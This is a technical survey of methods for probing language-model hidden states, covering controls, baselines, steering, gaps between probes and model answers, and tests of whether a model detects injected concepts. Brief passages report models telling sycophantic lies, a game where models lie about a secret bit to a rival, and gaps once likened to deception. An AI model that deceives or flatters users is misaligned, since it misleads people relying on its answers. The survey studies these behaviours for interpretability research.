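Y is the label and X is the predictor's input. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor gets no input. In a balanced set, the best such a predictor can do is give each label 50%, so its average surprise is 1 bit per text. If the best logistic regression always gives its chosen label 90% probability and is right 90% of the time, its average surprise is 0.47 bits, and the hidden states hold 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of usable information for it.

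If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot increase. For a limited observer, processing can create usable information, as decoding the message does. In the bakery set, no single choice predicts a contradiction, so a logistic regression that receives the three choices (open or closed, the first day and the second day) as separate inputs can do no better than assign every text a 50% probability of contradiction. The usable information is therefore exactly 0. If a model computes whether a text contains a contradiction and stores the result along one direction in its hidden state, a logistic regression on that state can get nearly 1 bit. In the logic experiment, the AUC was at most 0.60 up to the fourth layer and about 0.95 from the sixteenth.

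### What each control rules out

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat everything, including the choice of layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this 200 times per layer. If the real result beats almost all the shuffled ones, neither luck nor a flaw in the validation explains it. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and features such as text length, so it can't rule out that the probe relies on length. The medical study concludes from its shuffled labels that its probes (AUC 0.71 to 0.77 with the real labels) detect correctness rather than spurious structure, but this control can't establish that.

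Control tasks test whether the probe itself is doing the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

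| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network gains a tenth of a point on the real task, and it can memorise almost anything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were more selective by 5.4 points.

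Pimentel and colleagues reject this reasoning. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a probe that learns the task from the hidden states has shown that the information is there. That is right if the aim is to measure total information, but the raw text already determines that total. A linear probe is a sensible choice for finding out what information the model can easily use, because the model's own last step from hidden state to logits is also a weighted sum.

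Memorising words does little to help a probe on the bakery set, because every test scenario is new. A greater risk is that a hidden state with thousands of numbers mixes the three choices in so many ways that a linear probe can read almost any combination of them. The tester can check for this by regrouping the eight versions at random and training a probe on each new grouping. There are 35 ways to split the versions into two groups of four, and only one separates the contradictory texts from the consistent ones. Three others depend on a single choice and will be easy for a probe to learn. If probes do as well on most of the other 31 as on contradiction, their success on contradiction is not evidence that the model has computed whether a text contradicts itself.

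A control task should preserve the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the reasoning was. The researchers therefore created controls by shuffling the labels only among states at the same point in the reasoning. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

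### Baselines without the model, and without the context

Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the model's hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it is more accurate than both a word-count classifier and always guessing the more common class. Villuri and colleagues found that when a model writes free text, visible features of its answers can be as predictive as a probe.

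For their logic questions, where the model had to judge a candidate conclusion against a set of premises, the comparison looked like this:

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, full prompt | 0.96 |
| Hidden states, premises from another problem | 0.83 |
| Hidden states, conclusion without any premises | 0.82 |
| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.76 |
| A separate text encoder (a general-purpose model that turns text into numbers) | 0.64 |

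The probe clearly beats the text baselines, but most of its success doesn't depend on the premises, which are needed to judge whether a conclusion follows. The false conclusions were often negated versions of true ones, and negated sentences tend to sound less plausible. For conclusions made false by negation, the probe scored 0.93 without the premises. For conclusions made false by swapping two roles, which kept the words the same, it scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The increase from 0.59 to 0.92 is much better evidence of logical judgment than the overall score of 0.96.

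The researchers also built a task in which the candidate answer alone gives no evidence of whether it is correct. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the candidate states a final position for the ant. Every false position is the true end of another path. Without the moves, a probe scored exactly 0.50. With them, it scored 0.70 for paths of two or three steps and 0.58 for longer ones.

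The bakery set already has such trials, which contain only the sentence about Ana. A probe trained and tested on them should perform at chance. If it doesn't, a particular day has become associated with the contradictory texts.

### Probes on another model's states

Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on the same logic questions using the hidden states of a larger model from another family. The probe reached 0.990. Validity is a property of the text that any capable reader can detect, so this doesn't undermine the original result. This kind of control matters more when someone claims that a model has private knowledge, such as whether its own answer will be right.

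Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested that claim in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own states, and others used the states of a different model reading the same question. The experiments covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no reliable advantage over probes on another model's states.

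The explanation may be that models find the same questions hard. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, in the sense that both were right or both wrong. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the two models differed, without retraining the probes. The table gives the AUC from a model's own states minus the best AUC from another model's, at the best layer, in a version of the experiment that added a larger model:

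| Model | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH | GSM1K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.081 | +0.035 | +0.005 | −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.030 | +0.042 | −0.007 | −0.090 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.039 | +0.031 | +0.011 | −0.096 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.012 | +0.045 | +0.001 | +0.015 |

Seven of the eight factual differences are statistically significant, and none of the maths ones are. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have some private knowledge of whether they will recall a fact, but none of whether they will solve a maths problem. The advantage for facts is also small in absolute terms, since the percentages published with these differences imply that the models' own probes reached an AUC of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on the two factual sets. Part of the difference may also come from the other model's states being misleading. These questions were chosen so that one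 model answers correctly and the other doesn't, so any sign that the other model succeeded is evidence that the first one failed.

### When probes beat the model's output

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with measures taken from a model's output. They gave eleven models, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, questions along with correct and incorrect answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the probes separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97.

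For four of the models, the researchers also computed three output measures: P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true; the spread of its next-token probabilities; and the spread of meanings among several sampled answers. These measures reached only 0.44 to 0.64.

The advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three other data sets, and a simple classifier on the hidden states reached 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to the model confidently favouring the misconception on TruthfulQA, so that its output reflects the answer it favours rather than the correct one. They do not claim that internal measures are better in general.

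The comparison on TruthfulQA is somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples of misconceptions and P(True) did not. P(True) also varies with how it is measured. For Qwen2-7B, it was 0.64 in one of the paper's analyses and 0.48 in another.

Comparing a probe with a model's "yes" or "no" answers can mislead even more. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes classified 72% to 77% of code samples correctly, while the models' answers were correct for 49% to 52%. A strong bias towards one answer would produce that gap even if the margin between "yes" and "no" ranked the samples as well as the probe did.

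Cho and colleagues used a very simple classifier on the hidden states. It averaged the states for correct and incorrect answers separately, within a few dimensions chosen using the labels, and assigned each new answer to the nearer average. Its AUC was within 0.02 of the trained probe's. With GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave an AUC of 0.69 and 100 gave 0.76, so a tester with few examples can start with this method.

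### Whether a probe works on new data

A probe that works on held-out texts from one data set may fail on another. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes averaged 0.39–0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several data sets and testing on one left out raised this to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-trained models, but barely helped the three GPT-2 models. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), probes for detecting impossible statistics reached 0.995 within a subject area in one model but only 0.52–0.56 across areas, and a non-linear probe did no better. A text classifier's score can fall less than a probe's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained both to recognise unsafe requests. On prompts by other writers, the probes' scores fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, while the text classifier's fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

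Hidden states shift when the wording changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models about the same facts in different phrasings, formats, contexts and languages. They subtracted the shift that all facts had in common and measured what remained. Their published scores imply that in nine of the models the remaining shift was, on average, larger than the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind.

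A common direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In a model with 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but all of these probes did poorly (about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind, including sycophantic lies, so a shared direction existed that the narrower training sets had not been enough to find.

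Some probes score far below chance on new data, which usually means that two labels coincided in training. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models play a game in which they should tell a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could be tracking either. On rival trials, where the two are opposites, such a probe ranked the true bit with an AUC of 0.006. One trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same hidden states. A tester who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model had learned to erase the truth. (The prompt states the bit, so the second probe may just be reading a copy of it.)

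Retraining a probe doesn't always help. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) looked for signs that models recognise invalid reasoning when it happens to end in the right answer. A probe trained on clear-cut cases was right less than half the time, and one trained on all cases stayed near chance. Here, a linear probe may be unable to recover the information.

The word a model is about to write can also coincide with the label a probe is meant to learn. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed a model just before its reasoning named a wrong candidate. They could read the next name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In a different model and task, they could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. For the bakery set, the tester should train on both the question about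 contradiction and the question about consistency, because with only the first, "contradictory" and "the right answer is yes" are the same label.

Han and colleagues also show how to check a probe that finds nothing. They added an artificial signal for the final answer to the hidden states, and the probe detected it at a tenth of its full strength. The probe can therefore detect a signal of that form, though a real signal might take a different form.

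Some methods don't need labels. The best known, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores. Properties other than truth can also meet this requirement if they differ between the two versions. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, contrast-consistent search scored 0.54 to 0.85 on TruthfulQA, while trained probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

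### Readable by a probe, used by the model

Information that a probe can read may be a by-product that plays no part in the model's answers. To find out, the tester has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. With d as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, there are three ways to do it:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αd.
- Erasure removes each text's individual position along it: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d, where μ is the average hidden state.
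- Swapping copies the position from another text, g: h′ = h + ((g − h)·d)d.

Each intervention on a hidden state needs a control that changes the state by the same amount in a random direction, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), because any large change can alter the model's answer.

Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the direction their probe had found. The share of wrong answers on TruthfulQA went from 61% at one extreme of steering to 52% at the other, while steering along a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. Five other models responded similarly. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, although most of its errors remained. Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, after which probes did no better than chance, so the probes depended on it. Determining whether the model also depends on it requires examining the model's answers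 after the erasure.

The direction that works best for a probe can work poorly for steering. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Ying and colleagues found that steering with directions specific to one kind of truth widened the log-probability gap between correct and incorrect answers by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

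Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses a direction either, because a large α can push the hidden state to values that no real text produces. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to its middle layers, in 72 combinations of task and model. Steering worked in ten combinations where the lens found no answer, while the lens found an answer that steering could not produce in only three.

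Swapping avoids extreme values because it uses a value that a real text produced. The bakery texts suit this method because each contradictory text has a consistent partner that differs by one word. Suppose the contradictory text has a margin of 5 and its partner a margin of 1. The tester runs the model on the consistent text, replaces the hidden state's value along d with the one from the contradictory text, and lets the model finish. If the margin rises from 1 to 4, three quarters of the difference can pass through that direction. The tester should then swap the entire hidden state at the same layer and position. If this full swap raises the margin to 5 but the swap along d leaves it at 1, the probe has found information that the model does not use for this answer, at least at that point in the computation.

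## Finding where the discrimination is lost between hidden state and answer

When a probe can separate two kinds of text but the model's answers can't, the difference is lost somewhere between the hidden state and the answer. Researchers often say that models know more than they show, a description that covers several faults with different remedies. Moving a cut-off corrects one of them, but no cut-off helps when the model ranks the texts backwards.

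### Models that "know more than they show"

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answer probabilities in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, the probe was right on 88.6% of science questions and the answer probabilities on 84.1%. On general yes/no questions they were nearly equal, at 62.5% and 61.8%. The only large gap was on true-or-false claims, where the probe reached 71.0% and the answer probabilities 50.4%. A strong lean towards "true" or "false" in the model's answers could produce that gap on its own.

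Earlier studies had compared such gaps to deception, so Liu and colleagues counted the cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. These were rare except on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the probe was unsure while the answer was overconfident, or the two methods did better on different questions. The comparison also favoured the probe because it had learned from labelled examples. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on two of the three question sets.

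Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 there and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. The best measure from the output logits reached 0.75.

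Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. When asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model wrote "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe correctly picked Blaenavon. On questions where one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the probe's choice was correct 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the model's ordinary answer. A large gain is unsurprising here because the researchers selected questions that the model usually got wrong. Over all the trivia questions, the probe's choice was correct 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a majority vote over the 30 answers and 63% for the ordinary answer.

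*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for a model to have knowledge that its answers don't show, which neither of the previous studies did. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculates K, the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. K is much like an AUC computed within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score from its hidden states gives a higher average K than every score from its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

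The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat all three output scores for every model and every kind of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, P(True), which is the model's own rating of each answer. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

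One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) ranked the correct answer higher in five of the eight pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

A constant bias can't explain this gap, because each comparison is between answers to the same question. Training might explain part of it, since the probe was trained on a separate set of about 2,000 questions, while P(True) had no training on the task.

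### Several faults behind the same answer

The last step of a model's computation has the same form as a probe. The margin between "yes" and "no" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state h:

m = u·h

The weights u are the differences between the output weights of the two tokens. If the program can choose only between those two tokens, it prints "yes" when m is above zero. The readout is therefore a probe, but the tester did not choose its weights or its cut-off, and either can be wrong for the question.

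Suppose, for a simple case, that the final hidden state has two numbers. The first averages 2 for contradictory texts and 0 for consistent ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is always 5. A probe on the first number has an AUC of 0.92. What the margin shows depends on u:

| Fault | u | Average margin, contradictory | Average margin, consistent | AUC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
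| Misplaced threshold | (1, 1) | 7 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Misdirected readout | (0, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Inverted readout | (−1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 0.08 |

In all three cases, the model answers "yes" to almost every text. If the fault is a misplaced threshold, moving it from 0 to 6 makes 84% of the answers correct, but no threshold helps with the other two faults. If the first number had the same distribution for both kinds of text, the information would be absent and the probe would also score 0.50.

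Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses for a model's uninformative answers. If the margin ranks the texts well, the threshold is misplaced. If the probe does well but the margin is at chance, the readout is misdirected. If both do poorly, the probe has found no information that the readout could have lost.

### A verdict lost at the threshold

Qwen3-0.6B, which answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions, is close to a pure case of a misplaced threshold. Its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

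Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off to the margins, again holding out one logical structure at a time. A cut-off of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This is about the highest accuracy a single cut-off on these margins can achieve, because their d' is 1.72 and an unbiased observer with that sensitivity is right 81% of the time. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid. A cut-off estimated from meaningless placeholder texts gave an accuracy of only 55.9%.

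Larger models in the same family had less to correct:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced answer | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model scored lower in free text mostly because some of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01. A probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

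To see whether the threshold also explains sensitivity to wording, the researchers tested five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a natural meaning, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations from zero. The ranking of the texts by margin changed much less. For Phi-3.5-mini, the margin's AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968.

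Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted cut-off. With four examples, the 0.6B model's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly removed the model's lean toward one answer and taught it little about validity. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could achieve that, which suggests that the reasoning improved the evidence.

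The threshold account failed when the answer labels were arbitrary. When the models had to write "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the larger models' margins could reverse. With one order of the options, the 4B model's AUC was 0.03, so almost every invalid conclusion scored above almost every valid one. Accuracy stayed near 50% even after the researchers fitted a cut-off. They attribute the failure to the link between verdict and symbol, since the same model ranked the conclusions well when it could answer "yes" or "no".

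### Checks for false gaps

Villuri and colleagues also applied their method to the ant task, to check that it did not find a gap everywhere. In this task, the 0.6B model has to judge whether a series of moves ends at a stated position, and it again answered "yes" every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so there was little information to lose. With two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This gap is wider than the one in the logic task, and the margin is close to chance, so the fault looks more like a misdirected readout than a misplaced threshold. In a 1.7B model, the margin had an AUC of 0.80, and a fitted cut-off raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

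A different kind of false gap appeared when the researchers had models write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which were correct. When keyword matching determined correctness, ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, did about as well as the probes (AUCs of 0.870 and 0.856). When two other language models judged the answers instead, the visible features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points in the 4B model. The models had failed mostly by writing fragments, which anyone can spot without access to hidden states.

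Villuri and colleagues conclude that a study of freely written answers can't establish hidden knowledge without such a baseline. The warning is sound, but their test used logical conclusions, so it doesn't show that right and wrong answers to Orgad and colleagues' trivia questions differ in length or completeness.

### Answers that rank texts backwards

The six models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and Laubrock found a fault in them that no threshold can explain. The table gives d' before and after post-training, with the same prompt.

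| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
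| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

The probes separated the texts well in every model. A classifier that only counted words also did well, with a d' of 1.73 on the chats, so the information missing from the answers is largely ordinary differences in vocabulary and style. The models' answers reflected little of this information. The post-trained Qwen3 8B's answers had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper passages, which means that in a random pair of one human and one AI passage, the model rated the human one as more AI-like 76% of the time.

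Post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average across the model families (interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average decline was similar when Laubrock reworded the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three wordings.

Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship. This was backwards for the chats, because the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. But probes trained on the newspaper passages also ranked the chats backwards in the models where Laubrock tried this, with a d' of about −0.5, so a negative d' doesn't prove that a model reads one general "AI" direction backwards. A feature that marks AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat, and a model that applies the same rule to both will then be wrong about one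 of them.

Labelled examples helped here by improving the ranking, unlike in the logic task. Putting 16 in the prompt reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so the models' choice of cues could be partly corrected. But the post-trained models still scored lower than their base versions in all five comparisons. On the chats, Gemma 3 4B scored +0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after.

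The training experiment with 2,000 labelled news texts shows how such a rule can arise. It gave OLMo 2 7B a d' of 2.18 on the newspaper passages, 1.39 on the textbook summaries and −0.58 on the chats. Training with random labels left all three close to zero (−0.06, 0.03 and −0.21). Laubrock also fitted a probe for AI-written news to the base model, before this training, and applied it to the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the model trained on random ones. Training on correct labels had apparently connected the answer to information the model already represented, even where that information was misleading. The experiment does not explain what lowered sensitivity in the official post-training, because training on ordinary conversations, used as a baseline, did not reproduce the decline.

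### Negated statements and the opposite result

Post-training improved several models' judgments of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes at the last position separated true statements from false ones perfectly or nearly so in every model. The table shows d' for the answers, where 4.54 is the highest value that the test can register:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
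|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The two Gemma base models gave the words "True" and "False" little of their total probability, so their figures are less certain.)

The base version of Apertus answered "False" almost every time. Moving the threshold between "True" and "False" would not have helped, because the model also tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe trained on statements without "not" scored −1.43 on the negated statements, as if it responded only to whether the city and the country belong together. This may explain the model's backwards ranking.

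Apertus improved during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's fine-tuning data and a sample of Apertus's. Both contained many requests to judge whether a statement was true (2,685 in OLMo 2's data), but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that post-training improves the judgments it provides examples of, but a search of two data sets can't prove it.

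### Where in the network the change sits

The base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same architecture, so the lower layers of one can feed the upper layers of the other. Laubrock used such hybrids to find which layers accounted for the change. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a d' of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned one had a d' of 0.59. With the sources swapped, d' was −0.50. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference, but both hybrids fell outside the range of the two originals, so combining layers itself affects d'.

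Laubrock also exchanged hidden states between the two versions at selected prompt positions. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base version's states for the text left d' near zero (−0.11). Giving it the base version's states for the question and answer cue after the text raised d' to 0.41, almost the base level. The same exchange in OLMo 2 also restored d' to the base level.

From about the middle of the network onward, the positions after the text accounted for most or all of the difference, for both authorship and negated statements. The lower layers were less consistent. For negated statements in OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned version's layer 12 states for the statement itself into the base version produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same exchange never produced more than 23%. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model represents about a text as well as how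 it uses that representation to answer.

### What each account explains

Laubrock correctly objects that a misplaced threshold can't produce sensitivity below chance. The reversal with arbitrary labels in the study by Villuri and colleagues is another example of below-chance sensitivity. But the objection doesn't refute their explanation of the logic questions, where the margin ranked the conclusions well. The two studies found different faults in different tasks. Researchers could not have distinguished these faults from the answers alone, because Laubrock's models also gave nearly every text the same answer in most conditions.

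Post-training changed how Laubrock's models ranked texts, but it didn't create the misplaced threshold in Qwen3-0.6B. The base version of that model already answered "yes" to almost every logic question, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the base 4B model was well centred.

Model size can't explain the disagreement. The probe's lead over the margin shrank with size on the logic questions, but Gemma 3 12B still ranked the chats backwards. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found a gap in Qwen3-14B on sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John leaves although Mary is the nearer noun. With "told" instead of "promised", Mary leaves. A probe got all the sentences right, while the model picked the right paraphrase for 95.8% of those in which the nearer noun was correct and only 58.3% of the others.

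Part of that gap comes from a bias towards the nearer noun. If choosing the nearer noun counts as "yes", the hit rate is 0.958 and the false-alarm rate is 0.417. Under the equal-width model, removing the bias would raise overall accuracy from 77% to about 83%, still well below the probe's. The remaining gap is uncertain because the test has only 48 sentences and the probe's score is the best over many layers and combinations of positions.

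How much discrimination is lost between hidden state and answer seems to depend more on the task than on the model's size. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tested six models that compare images and corrected their answers for bias before comparing them with a probe. When the matching items were exact copies, the probe was still 15 to 25 percentage points more accurate in five of the six models. On more realistic matching tasks, the probe was within a few points of the corrected answers. The same kind of probe was used for all the tasks, so its extra flexibility can't explain the gap on exact copies.

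A model can lose discrimination both in computing the scores of the answer options and in choosing an answer from them. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* measures how much of the loss a better decision rule could recover from those scores. Five models that chose among four emotions were right 47% of the time on average, while probes were right 75% of the time. Correcting for favoured options improved the answers in all ten combinations of model and data set. But for Phi-4-MM on one data set, the model's answers were right 27.9% of the time, the best rule based on the four option scores 35.4%, and the probe 72.2%. A better rule could therefore recover only 7.5 of the 44.3 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe.

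Villuri and colleagues write that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their logic results support this for yes/no questions with natural answer words. The gap measured by Gekhman and colleagues needs another explanation, because ranking answers to the same question involves no threshold. The cause of some other published gaps is unknown. Ding and Zhang showed that their probe gave the opposite answer when they swapped cause and effect in the premises, and that random directions stayed at chance. But they compared the probe with whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable, so a misplaced threshold may account for part of their gap.

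### From the pattern to a diagnosis

For the bakery set, the tester compares the margin's AUC with the probe's on the same held-out scenarios. If a word-count classifier does as well as the probe, the gap between the two AUCs may concern only how the model uses surface cues, as in Laubrock's authorship task.

| Answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
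| Poor in free text, good when forced | High | High | Format failure | Restrict the permitted tokens or read the margin |
| Nearly all the same | High | About equal to the margin's | Misplaced threshold | Fit a cut-off on other scenarios, or add worked examples |
| Poor | Above 0.5 | Clearly higher than the margin's | Partly misdirected readout, often with a misplaced threshold | Fit a cut-off and report the gap that remains; try letting the model reason first |
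| Poor | About 0.5 | High | Misdirected readout | Don't adjust the cut-off; try labelled examples of the same kind of text, and swap hidden states to test whether the model uses the information |
| Poor or nearly all the same | Well below 0.5 | High | Inverted readout | Replace arbitrary symbols with plain words and check which cues the answers follow; reverse the scores only if the inversion holds on new texts of the same kind |
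| At chance | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | No information detected | Try easier items, other layers or reasoning; record the ability as undetected, not absent |
| Any | High | Lower than the margin's | Inadequate probe | Add training data or probe the final hidden state, from which the model computes the margin |

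## Whether a model can detect a change to its own internal state

In the tests described so far, the two kinds of trial differed in their text. A tester who has the model's weights can also keep the text the same, change the hidden states on half of the trials, and ask the model whether anything has changed. The tester makes the change and so knows the right answer. Researchers have run this test with yes/no questions, forced choice, confidence ratings, answer probabilities and probes. The results range from chance to perfect, sometimes for the same model.

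### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a form of steering called concept injection on Claude models:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record its hidden state at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average hidden state. The remaining vector represents what is particular to bread.
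3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on some trials. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, add a multiple of the bread vector to its hidden states at the same layer.

The control trials skip the last step. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed detection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" could work out the answer from its own text.

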